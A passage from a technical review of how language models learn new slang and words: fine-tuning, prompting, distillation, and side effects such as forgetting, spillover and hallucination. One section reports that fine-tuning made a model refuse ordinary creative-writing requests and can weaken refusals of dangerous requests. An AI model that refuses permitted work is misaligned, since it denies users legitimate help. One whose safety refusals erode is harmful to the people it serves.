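Fine-tuning improved the models' written definitions but had almost no effect on their multiple-choice scores. Wu and Sun suggest that the models had learned to write more like a dictionary, and the comparison with GPT-4o supports this. Training on human slang closed about 60 per cent of the gap to GPT-4o in writing definitions but only 5 per cent in choosing them. Better understanding should have improved both. On a second set of slang, from film subtitles, the same model's written definitions also improved, while its accuracy at choosing definitions fell from 84.4 to 82.8 per cent.

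Training on 800 examples also evidently changed how Llama made up slang, though not how well it understood slang. Llama's invented words averaged 1.70 meaningful parts before the training, and GPT-4o's averaged between 2.4 and 2.6. After training on GPT-4o's coinages, Llama's average rose to about 2.0.

These results show that fine-tuning on a batch of slang entries won't prepare a model for slang that appears later. They do not show that fine-tuning fails to teach the words in the training set, because the test used different terms. A model could have learned all 800 of its training terms perfectly and gained nothing on this test.

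Wang and colleagues used a similar design with more examples. They trained models by LoRA on 2,401 Chinese expressions and tested them on 600 others, with a separate set of added weights for each task and prompt language. These are the results for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and English prompts:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the English equivalent ($F_1$, out of 100) | 54.6 | 86.7 |
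| Explaining the meaning, human score (0 to 5) | 1.84 | 2.60 |
| Explaining the meaning, score from a model (0 to 5) | 2.16 | 2.17 |
| Deciding whether an expression is harmful ($F_1$, out of 100) | 58.6 | 65.9 |

The "before" scores come from the full list of expressions. This probably matters little for the first task, because GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the full list (87.1) as on the 600 (87.6). After training, the small model chose equivalents almost as well as GPT-5.5, but people rated its explanations well below GPT-5.5's 3.13.

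The gain most likely came from the model learning how the questions were built. GPT-5.5 had drafted the same three kinds of wrong option for each question: a literal translation, an option on a related topic, and an option with a similar purpose but a different meaning. A model trained on 2,401 such sets can learn to reject the literal option without knowing the expression. Wang and colleagues also attribute the gain partly to the model learning the format and how to tell options apart. They could have measured this effect by hiding the Chinese expression and having the trained model choose from the English options alone.

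The human scores for explanations may be misleading in the same way. GPT-5.5's score rose from 3.13 to 4.02 when the prompt included two worked examples about other expressions. The examples can't have taught it the meanings of the test items, so they must have shown it what kind of answer the raters wanted. Some of the smaller model's gain could have the same cause, especially since the model that judged its explanations did not score them higher.

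Fine-tuning can, however, teach a general skill for handling new words. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes Minnow, a version of Llama-3 8B trained to work out a word's meaning from examples in the prompt. In one example, an unknown verb described what food did to a patient. The original model defined the verb as "a type of food". Minnow's definition, making something more intense or strong, was much closer to the true answer, "revitalizes". In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), training a small model to apply definitions helped it follow new meanings assigned to familiar labels. Models trained in these ways still need someone to supply the example sentence or the definition.

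This kind of training may also need a lot of data. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to define new senses from example sentences outperformed GPT-3.5 but that a few thousand training examples may not be enough.

### Classifying text without understanding it

An earlier result seems more favourable to fine-tuning on slang. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, asked models whether sentences from film subtitles contained slang. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, reached an $F_1$ score of 84.2 after training on labelled examples, about the same as GPT-4's 84.4 without that training. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 from 84.0 to 90.1. RoBERTa did better than GPT-4 at picking out the slang word itself (71.4 against 64.1), partly because GPT-4 often didn't follow the required answer format.

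Detecting slang is easier than interpreting it, because a word used as slang often changes its part of speech or looks odd beside its neighbours. Sun and colleagues give the example of a jacket described as "blazing", which can mean "excellent" in American slang or express anger in British slang. A detector can correctly flag the word as slang in both countries without encoding either meaning. Their description of the method suggests that they kept the small models' original weights fixed and trained only a classifier on top. If so, the training taught RoBERTa nothing new about any slang word, and the classifier only learned which existing signals to use.

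Conversely, a model can get better at predicting new text without getting better at classifying it. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) gave copies of BERT, another small model, extra training, each on a million Reddit comments from a single month. On text from the same month, these copies predicted hidden words 1.03 per cent better, on average, than a copy trained on a million comments from all 36 months. They were not clearly better at identifying which of five political forums a comment came from.

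Most of the improvement in prediction came from nouns. Proper nouns made up less than 5 per cent of the hidden tokens but accounted for 37 per cent of the gain. For example, a model trained on comments from October 2018 would be more likely to predict the name "Kavanaugh", because the Senate was then confirming Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. But people in all the political forums were presumably discussing Kavanaugh, so the name did little to distinguish the forums.

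Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, similarly found across eight tasks that newer unlabelled text helped much less than fine-tuning on labelled examples from the test period. Over five years, a model's $F_1$ score could fall by 40 points at identifying the party of the politician who wrote a tweet, but by only 1 point at predicting the rating in a restaurant review. Changing language can't explain all of the 40-point fall, because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

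Recent evidence on whether this still holds is indirect. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), continued pretraining on Bashkir, a language of Russia, made Mistral-7B slightly worse at predicting text but raised its classification score by 4 points. The experiment tested a new language rather than newer text, but it shows that the two measures can still move in opposite directions in a much larger model.

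How much newer text helps with classification depends on the task. Newer tweets helped the models of Amba Hombaiah and colleagues predict country hashtags, a task that depends on current topics. A filter for new insults also depends on recent changes, so newer text should help it somewhat, but recent labelled examples are likely to help more.

### The same information in a prompt

Researchers can measure how much fine-tuning loses by giving a model the same information in its prompt and comparing the results. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used mostly nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The prompt contained the whole training set or, for the largest sets, an eighth of it.

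Lampinen and colleagues first repeated the reversal experiment with the invented celebrities. The fine-tuned model scored near zero on reversed questions, while the model with the facts in its prompt was nearly perfect. The gap was smaller for comparisons that used nonsense words, in which the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The researchers think nonsense words may make long prompts harder for the model to use.

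A third experiment comes closer to learning vocabulary. The researchers took real facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles. For instance, "Gruds are a type of abmes" stands for "dogs are a type of mammal". Fine-tuning alone gave better than chance results on reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answer from other sentences about the same animals. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better overall.

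Some of the categories appeared in only one training fact, which named the larger group they belonged to. The model had to infer the category's other properties from that group. It did this poorly after fine-tuning, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped. Similarly, a model given only a bare definition such as "an angel shot is a kind of distress code" has to infer everything else from its knowledge of distress codes, and neither fine-tuning nor prompting makes that reliable.

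Park and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on news with putting the news in its prompt. They used 75 invented news items, with five questions about the consequences of each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights using rank-16 LoRA. Models with at least 3 billion weights answered well when the news was in the prompt, but much worse after fine-tuning on the news alone.

Most of the items are facts, but one is also a neologism. It defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y) \cdot y$, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. The question requires the model to use the word, not just repeat its definition. With better training examples, fine-tuning did almost as well as prompting on mathematics and programming, but it gained less on discoveries, records and world events. A mathematical definition contains everything the model needs to use the word, but a definition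 of "angel shot" leaves out who would say the phrase, how quietly, and what a bartender would do next. Results for slang are therefore likely to resemble those for world events more closely.

The two methods can also interfere with each other. In most of the training runs, learning a news item made the model worse, at least temporarily, at answering questions when the same item was in the prompt. Longer training often reversed this. A developer who both fine-tunes a model on a phrase and puts its definition in the prompt should test the combination.

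### Writing better training examples

Since models use a definition fairly well when they can see it, a developer can have the model write its own training examples. Park and colleagues put each news item in the prompt and tried three kinds of examples:

- Paraphrases restated the news in different words.
- Implications stated what would follow from it.
- Self-generated questions covered related matters. The model wrote the questions first and then answered each one in a new conversation, with the news still in the prompt.

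They produced 1,024 conversations for each item and then fine-tuned the model without the news in the prompt. In the runs shown for the 14-billion-weight model, paraphrases were ineffective. Implications and questions both helped considerably, and questions gave the best and steadiest results. This fits the reversal experiments, where 30 paraphrases of every fact did not help the model answer questions in the other direction. A question such as "Should a bartender pour an angel shot?" makes the model practise a new task, while a paraphrase only rewords the old one.

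The position of the definition in a training example greatly affects how much the model learns. When Park and colleagues trained on the same questions and answers but put the news earlier in the conversation, the models learned almost nothing, an effect they call contextual shadowing. This follows from the loss, because a model that can read the news already expects the right answer, so $1 - p$ is small and the weights barely change. If a training document begins with a glossary, the model could learn little from the later examples for the same reason. Developers can avoid this by placing the definitions and the example sentences in separate training examples.

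Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of single statements. They also gave it the whole training set and asked what it could infer from each document combined with the others. Adding these inferences to the training data improved fine-tuning in nearly every test, and in many cases fine-tuning then worked better than putting the original data in the prompt. The reversal tests then partly measure memory rather than reasoning, because the model may have trained on the statement it has to produce. That is a weakness in a study of generalization, but it is acceptable to a developer who only wants the model to handle a new phrase correctly.

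Synthetic continued pretraining, a 2024 method from Yang and colleagues, applies the idea to whole collections of documents. As Lampinen and colleagues describe it, a model lists the people, places and other subjects in the documents and writes new text about the links between them. For "angel shot", the subjects might be bartenders, bad dates and taxis. The new text would connect the phrase to each of them, much as ordinary writing does for a common word.

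All these methods depend on the quality of the model that writes the examples. Park and colleagues trained models of each size on examples written by models of every other size. Good results on mathematics and programming required both models to be capable, and a stronger model in one role did not make up for a weak one in the other.

Wu and Sun found that human slang often deals with sex, money and insults, while GPT-4o's slang is more often about energy, excitement and playfulness. They suggest that training for safe and polite answers may be the reason. GPT-4o also invented new words much more often than it gave old words new senses, whereas the human dictionary was more evenly balanced between the two. A developer who let such a model write all the training examples could end up with a polite version of a rude word, and with too few old words used in new senses. It would be safer to start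 from real sentences and use the model to vary the questions about them.

### Moving a prompt's effect into the weights

Self-generated questions train a model on the text that it wrote with the definition in view. Context distillation goes further and copies its probabilities. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that has the definition $d$ in its prompt and a student that doesn't. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the training program minimises

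$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid d, x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Only the student's weights change. Ordinary fine-tuning would tell the student that the next token was "help", but this loss also tells it that "assistance" would have been nearly as good and "whiskey" much worse. Contextual shadowing doesn't arise, because the student never sees the definition.

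Several methods from 2026 differ mainly in what the teacher model sees and who writes the answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the student model wrote its own answers and the teacher guided each token. On questions about new facts, the student reached 89 per cent accuracy when the teacher's prompt included the source article and a correct answer, and 75 per cent when it included only the article. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) likewise gives the teacher the question with its correct answer. A dictionary entry for a new idiom is more like the article alone, so a developer who wants the higher accuracy would also have to write correct answers.

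*MixSD* (2026) builds the training answer one token at a time from the original model's predictions, some of which the model makes with the correct answer in its prompt. The text therefore tends to state the new fact in words the model would have used anyway. The aim is to disturb the model's other abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested ways to teach students new knowledge, using two sets of questions about documents. Students trained only on their own answers did consistently worse than students trained on the teacher's, even though a student writes its own answers once deployed. The students trained only on their own answers had the most trouble where a document held information they could not have guessed.

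The angel shot shows why this would happen with an opaque idiom. When asked what it is, the student starts to describe a cocktail of whiskey and cream. The teacher can penalize the word "cocktail", but once the answer reads "a cocktail made of whiskey and", even a teacher that has the correct meaning will predict an ingredient next, so the student gets little practice at describing a call for help. With a transparent word such as "doomscrolling", the student's first attempt would probably be close enough for the teacher's corrections to be useful. For opaque phrases and new senses, it makes more sense to let the teacher write the answers, at least at first.

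These distillation results concern facts and documents, not slang. Answering 89 per cent of questions about an article correctly is roughly comparable to passing the definition test and perhaps some of the interpretation test. It is little evidence that the student would suggest an angel shot to someone who needed one, or make the request for help clear in Chinese.

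## What else fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for other words and facts, so a developer can successfully teach it "angel shot" and still end up with a worse model. After the update, the model may answer unrelated questions incorrectly, use the new phrase where it doesn't belong, handle older meanings less reliably, or respond in a different manner. Researchers have measured these side effects mostly on facts and skills, so applying their results to words takes some inference.

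### Wrong answers after learning new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed the experiment that later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model without post-training, and short factual questions, such as where a place is. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they collected 170 answers to each, using ten prompts with different worked examples. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

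The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them and did worse on other questions. Across the runs, test accuracy in percentage points was roughly

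$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half costs about four points. The average hides larger losses on the facts that the model knew best. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 96 per cent of those questions correctly at the early stopping point and 56 per cent at the end.

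In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In their main example, they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93 per cent and then fell to 78. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96 per cent.

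There are two main explanations for the fall. A model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge may pick up a habit of guessing, or the new facts may disturb old ones stored in the same weights. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by making up places and teaching a model which real country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. A habit of guessing should lower accuracy equally in both cases. Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by 39 points, while training on identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

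With 10,000 invented places, the damage rose steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed city names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed city names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
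| Mixed city names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that links a vector for each subject, $k$, to an answer. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" as an answer about Milan also changes, by an amount proportional to

$$\eta\,(k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product is large for similar subjects and small for unrelated ones. A real network is more complicated, but this simple account correctly predicts the order of the rows in the table.

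The experiment is good evidence against guessing as the main cause of errors about things the model used to know. It is weaker evidence about errors on things the model never knew, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on known facts. A habit of guessing may still explain those errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of their training answers about unfamiliar facts. A model trained on confident definitions of fifty words it didn't know might then confidently define a word that doesn't exist.

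Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in a set of ordinary chat examples into claims and checked which ones Qwen 3 4B could already recall. They then trained copies of the model on answers in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known. When the copies described 500 real subjects, web evidence supported 84.7, 78.7 and 79.0 per cent of their claims respectively. The copy trained only on known claims also declined to answer 97 times, compared with 45 and 22 times for the others, so some of its advantage came from avoiding difficult subjects.

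In another test, they asked about plausible concepts with invented names. A model with ordinary fine-tuning declined 44 per cent of these questions. The best model in this test, whose training answers left out anything the original model couldn't recall, declined 66 per cent. But the precision scores imply that it also declined about 27 per cent of the questions about real concepts, up from 12 per cent, which is a considerable drawback for a developer worried about made-up definitions.

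Most of the remedies are awkward for teaching new words. Stopping early leaves the new material mostly unlearned, and filtering out unknown facts removes the new words. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With this change, training for longer did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered, but it answered fewer than 60 per cent of all the questions. A developer could train the model to reply "I don't know" when asked about invented words and to give real definitions for the words on the list. It would also be sensible to keep the rest of each example familiar, since a sentence about angel shots need not mention an obscure bar.

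The most suitable remedy is the self-distillation method of Kaplan and colleagues. They first train the model briefly on known facts and save a frozen copy. They then teach the new facts with the usual loss plus a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{new facts}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

The copy is used to keep the rest of the model from changing and, unlike the teacher in context distillation, is not given the new information. With the copy, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights helped much less. Training only the attention layers also protected the known facts, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones.

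### New words in the wrong places

A model that learns a new word can also start to overuse it in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this spillover, which they call priming, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 ordinary words for a colour, place, job or food, usually in a strange setting. In one, people most often associated joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also used "vermilion" to describe the colour of human skin, sand and polluted water.

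The researchers added one text at a time to ordinary training data, usually in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then gave the model unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and calculated

$$S = \text{average over openings } q \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid q)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid q)}$$

where $w$ is the learned word. A score of 1 means no change. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't directly show how often a user would see the word. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives the same score as a rise from one in a thousand to one in ten, but only the second would be obvious in conversation.

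The best predictor of spillover was the probability the model gave the word at that point in the text before training. Spillover usually followed when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above that level. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures to a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce spillover. Openings on other themes showed much less of it.

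Sun and colleagues don't know why surprise matters so much. One possibility is that learning an unlikely word requires a larger change to the model, which affects more of its answers. In PaLM 2, spillover did rise with memorisation during the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama it didn't.

New slang will nearly always be surprising by this measure. Suppose a developer trains a model on fifty sentences that use "blazing" to mean "excellent". Openings that call for praise are most at risk, so the model might describe a film, a dissertation or a job applicant as blazing. With "angel shot", the model might instead include the phrase in a list of popular drinks, which would undo the lesson. These are extrapolations, because the 12 words in the experiment were ordinary ones with established meanings. A new word that the software splits into several tokens could behave differently.

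Sun and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is to rewrite the text so that the word is less surprising. For example, a text stating that ripe bananas are vermilion was changed to say that they are a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". On the 48 texts with the worst spillover, this reduced the median score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in the other models. For slang, a developer might write that a singer was superb or, as her fans put it, blazing.

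This advice is in tension with the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found, where a model learned almost nothing from examples that gave the answer away beforehand. In the spillover experiment, the models still memorised the original sentence, but the experiment did not test whether they could use the word in a new task. A lead-in that only hints at the meaning may be a reasonable compromise, but the developer would have to check that the word had stopped spreading and that the model could still interpret it.

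The second, stranger remedy was to cancel the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes after training and keep the rest. The median spillover score in PaLM 2 fell by 96 per cent, while the model retained the text and predicted Wikipedia about as well as before. The same procedure reduced spillover in Gemma and Llama. Cancelling only 4 per cent had little effect in PaLM 2. Without knowing why this works, it is hard to tell whether 8 per cent would also suit an update with hundreds of words.

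A simpler precaution, which the researchers did not test, would be to include training examples on the same themes that use ordinary words. If fifty film reviews all call good films "blazing", the training set has no examples of praising a film in other words. When the researchers put a text in the prompt instead of training on it, the link between surprise and spillover was much weaker, which is one argument for keeping fast-changing slang out of the weights.

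### Forgetting a word's older sense

Semantic neologisms seem particularly prone to the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. The new "ice" has the same token and embedding as the old one, whereas "Bergadena" only resembles the names of real cities. Surrounding words help the model separate the two senses of "ice", since a sentence about chargers produces a different internal representation from one about a frozen lake. A question such as "What is ice?" provides no such context.

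The training examples can make this worse. If every example uses "ice" for a petrol car, a model can lower its loss by making that sense more likely in every context. Examples of the old sense would penalise that shortcut. They are a form of replay for one word instead of the whole language. They should include questions with no context to indicate the sense, as well as sentences about drinks and winter roads.

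Several recent methods reduce forgetting more generally. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, limit an update to a small part of the model. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one of the ordinary layers. The memory layer has a million slots, each holding trainable numbers, and the model looks up only a few of them for each token. For each batch of new text, the training program ranks the slots by

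$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the batch used slot $i$, $B$ is a collection of 1,000 batches of general text, and $b(i)$ is how many of those used the slot. A slot scores highly if the new text uses it a lot and general text seldom does. The program changes only the top few hundred slots and leaves everything else fixed.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on a different set of factual questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning and 71 per cent after LoRA, but only 11 per cent after sparse updates, which taught it at least as many of the new facts as the other methods. The LoRA result is concerning because developers often choose LoRA first for small updates.

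The ranking might suit new senses of old words. General text would often use the slots for frozen water, so the program would probably leave them unchanged and store the car sense in slots linked to charging and parking. That would protect the old sense, but the word alone might then never retrieve the new one. Few deployed models have memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to models after pretraining. In its tests, sparse updates caused little forgetting, while the models learned less from full fine-tuning, which also badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

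In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a general cause of forgetting. They trained a small Qwen model to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools, either by fine-tuning it on given answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. When the two methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged the model's older abilities much less.

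The difference comes from how far training moves the model's predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as the KL divergence between the original and updated models on prompts from the new task. This divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition network. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less accurately. Reinforcement learning moves the predictions less because it strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives.

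In the image network, forgetting depended more on the training answers than on the choice of algorithm. The researchers trained the network to tell odd digits from even ones, and accepted any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Ordinary training on arbitrary correct labels caused a lot of forgetting. When they calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions and trained on those instead, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

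A definition also has many correct wordings, so a developer should prefer one the model would be likely to write. However, reinforcement learning alone would be a poor way to teach an opaque idiom. If the model never describes an angel shot as a call for help, training has no correct answer to reward.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* gets around this by giving the teacher copy a correct example, while the student still learns from answers it writes itself. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The score for older abilities is the average of six tests of reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

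| Training | New task (%) | Older abilities (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| Science, ordinary | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| Science, self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |
| Tool use, ordinary | 63.2 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 70.6 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Medicine, ordinary | 35.5 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
| Medicine, self-distillation | 40.2 | 65.4 | 72.3 |

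Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model making good use of the example in its prompt. On science questions, the version of the model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 14-billion version did 7 points better. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) discusses failures of similar methods in models that reason at length before answering, so success on the tasks in the table may not carry over to all of today's assistants.

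None of these experiments tested word meanings. A model could forget one sense of "ice" and still answer nearly every science question correctly, so its scores on older abilities would hardly change. A developer needs to test both senses of each word before and after the update, in contexts that make the sense clear and in questions that give no context.

### Changes in manner and refusals

The last column of the table measures how often the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. Ordinary training on science questions more than halved this score, although nothing in the task called for ignoring instructions. The model presumably learned the format and length of the training answers along with the chemistry.

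Fine-tuning on answers that are too brief can also damage a model's reasoning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports a test of OLMo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers that contained no reasoning, the model's average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. With self-distillation, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7 per cent. A vocabulary update made of one-line definitions could have a similar effect on an assistant that users expect to think a problem through.

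Self-distillation can change a model's style in unintended ways. Because the teacher has a text in its prompt, it sometimes begins an answer with a phrase like "Based on the text", and the student learns to do the same even though it has no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss largely removed the problem. Without this fix, a model that learned slang this way might begin its replies by referring to a dictionary entry that the user can't see.

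Fine-tuning can also change how often a model refuses requests. Becker and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different shares of known claims, with the same number of refusals in each copy's examples. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the copy trained only on known claims declined 214 times, and the other two declined 13 and 4 times. In a separate test of following instructions, the model that had done best on invented names refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Whoever prepares the data may not intend such refusals.

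An update could also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, which is a more serious worry than a change in its refusals for lack of knowledge. Safety researchers have found that fine-tuning can do this even when the examples look harmless. This matters for vocabulary updates because much human slang deals with sex, money and insults, as Wu and Sun found. The experiments on forgetting and spillover did not measure refusals of dangerous requests or use profane examples, so they can't show how much risk a slang update carries.

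Developers can reduce the risk that a model picks up the tone of vulgar new words by writing the training answers in the assistant's normal voice. The loss usually covers only the answer, so a vulgar word in the user's question doesn't directly train the model to say it, but an answer written as a string of insults trains the model to insult people. Some new words must appear in the answers because the model has to learn to name them, but an answer can mention a word without adopting its tone. Including ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals in the same training set should also help preserve the assistant's manner.

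### Many small updates

A developer who wants to keep up with slang would fine-tune the model repeatedly, perhaps every month. None of these studies tested repeated fine-tuning on vocabulary. The closest evidence comes from research on facts and skills, and it is clearest for forgetting.

Lin and colleagues found that a model lost much of its earlier knowledge after learning 1,000 facts in sequence, even with only one training step on each batch. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* describes a model that learned science, tool use and medicine in turn. It lost much of each skill once it started on the next with ordinary fine-tuning, but kept all three with self-distillation. Several years of monthly updates would involve far more than three, and small losses can add up. If each update erased 2 per cent of the remaining old facts, twelve updates would erase more than a fifth of them.

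The memory account of Kaplan and colleagues suggests how the damage might grow. The disturbance to an old fact is roughly proportional to

$$\eta\sqrt{M\,\overline{\rho^2}}$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts and $\overline{\rho^2}$ is their average squared overlap with the old one. Four times as many new facts would double the disturbance, and facts that the model holds only weakly would go first. For vocabulary, the overlap probably matters more than the count. Fifty unrelated coinages might do less harm to the word "ice" than a single new sense of it. The formula describes facts learned in one training run, however, and separate runs may not add up in the same way.

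Spillover from several new words may simply add up. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on two texts with different themes at once, each spread about as much as it would have alone. If that also holds for larger numbers, the model will overuse each new word, and a year of updates would leave it using many slang terms where they don't belong. Words with the same theme, such as ten new terms of praise, might compete with each other instead, but this experiment can't show whether they do because it used only two texts, with different themes.

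Learning more new facts should also cause a model to make more errors, at least if the relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found within single fine-tuning runs holds across several. These experiments give no basis for predicting how a model's manner or its refusals of dangerous requests will change.

A developer can limit the build-up by starting each update from the same original model and training it on the full list of new words so far. The list would still grow, but errors from one month's training would not carry over into the next. If the developer updates last month's model instead, a copy of that model makes a poor anchor for self-distillation, because it already contains the errors from earlier updates.

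## Adding a word vector or editing selected weights

A developer can try to avoid the side effects of fine-tuning by changing far fewer weights. One option is to give a new word its own token and train only that token's embedding, or vector. Another is model editing, which calculates a small change to one or a few layers so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. Adding a vector is safer, but the vector seems to capture a word's general meaning better than its details. Neither method suits an old word with a new sense.

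### What happens to an unfamiliar word

A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may split a new word into several pieces. In an example from Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, a tokenizer with a token list built from 2013 tweets splits "griezmann", the surname of a French footballer, into "gr", "ie", "zman" and "n". Each piece carries associations from the other words it appears in, and these can be misleading. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of "palatable", split into "pal", "at" and "able". None of these pieces relates to taste, and "pal" suggests a friend.

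When the tokenizer splits a familiar word into pieces, the model's layers put them back together. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) traces this for the name "Layla", which is split into "L", "ay" and "la". The model combines the first two pieces in its first layer and represents the whole name by the fifth. It has no stored meaning for a word coined after its training cutoff, so it must rely on the pieces and the rest of the sentence.

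Splitting words into pieces probably isn't the main reason models misunderstand new ones. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), models generally do better when the tokenizer leaves every word in the input whole. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, so rarity could explain some of the difference. Zheng and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern among neologisms. Llama's tokenizer split lexical neologisms into the shortest pieces, averaging 2.36 characters, yet models defined and translated these words best. It split semantic neologisms into the longest pieces, averaging 3.24 characters, and models did worst on them.

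With a dedicated token, a word no longer depends on its pieces, and the model can write it in one step. But the token's vector means nothing until someone sets it. Dobler and colleagues added tokens for common medical words to eight open models and compared ways of setting the vectors without further training of the models:

| How the new vectors were set | Average score on medical tests (%) |
|---|---|
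| No new tokens, words left in pieces | 66.5 |
| Random numbers | 57.5 |
| Average of the pieces' vectors | 60.8 |
| Next-token training of the new vectors | 63.0 |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 |

All of these methods scored below leaving the words split into their existing tokens. Token Distillation came closest by training each vector until the model responded to it much as it had to the original tokens. It set 2,500 vectors in under ten minutes on one GPU, but it can only copy the meaning the model already gives a word. If the model treats "angel shot" as the name of a cocktail, the new token will have that meaning too.

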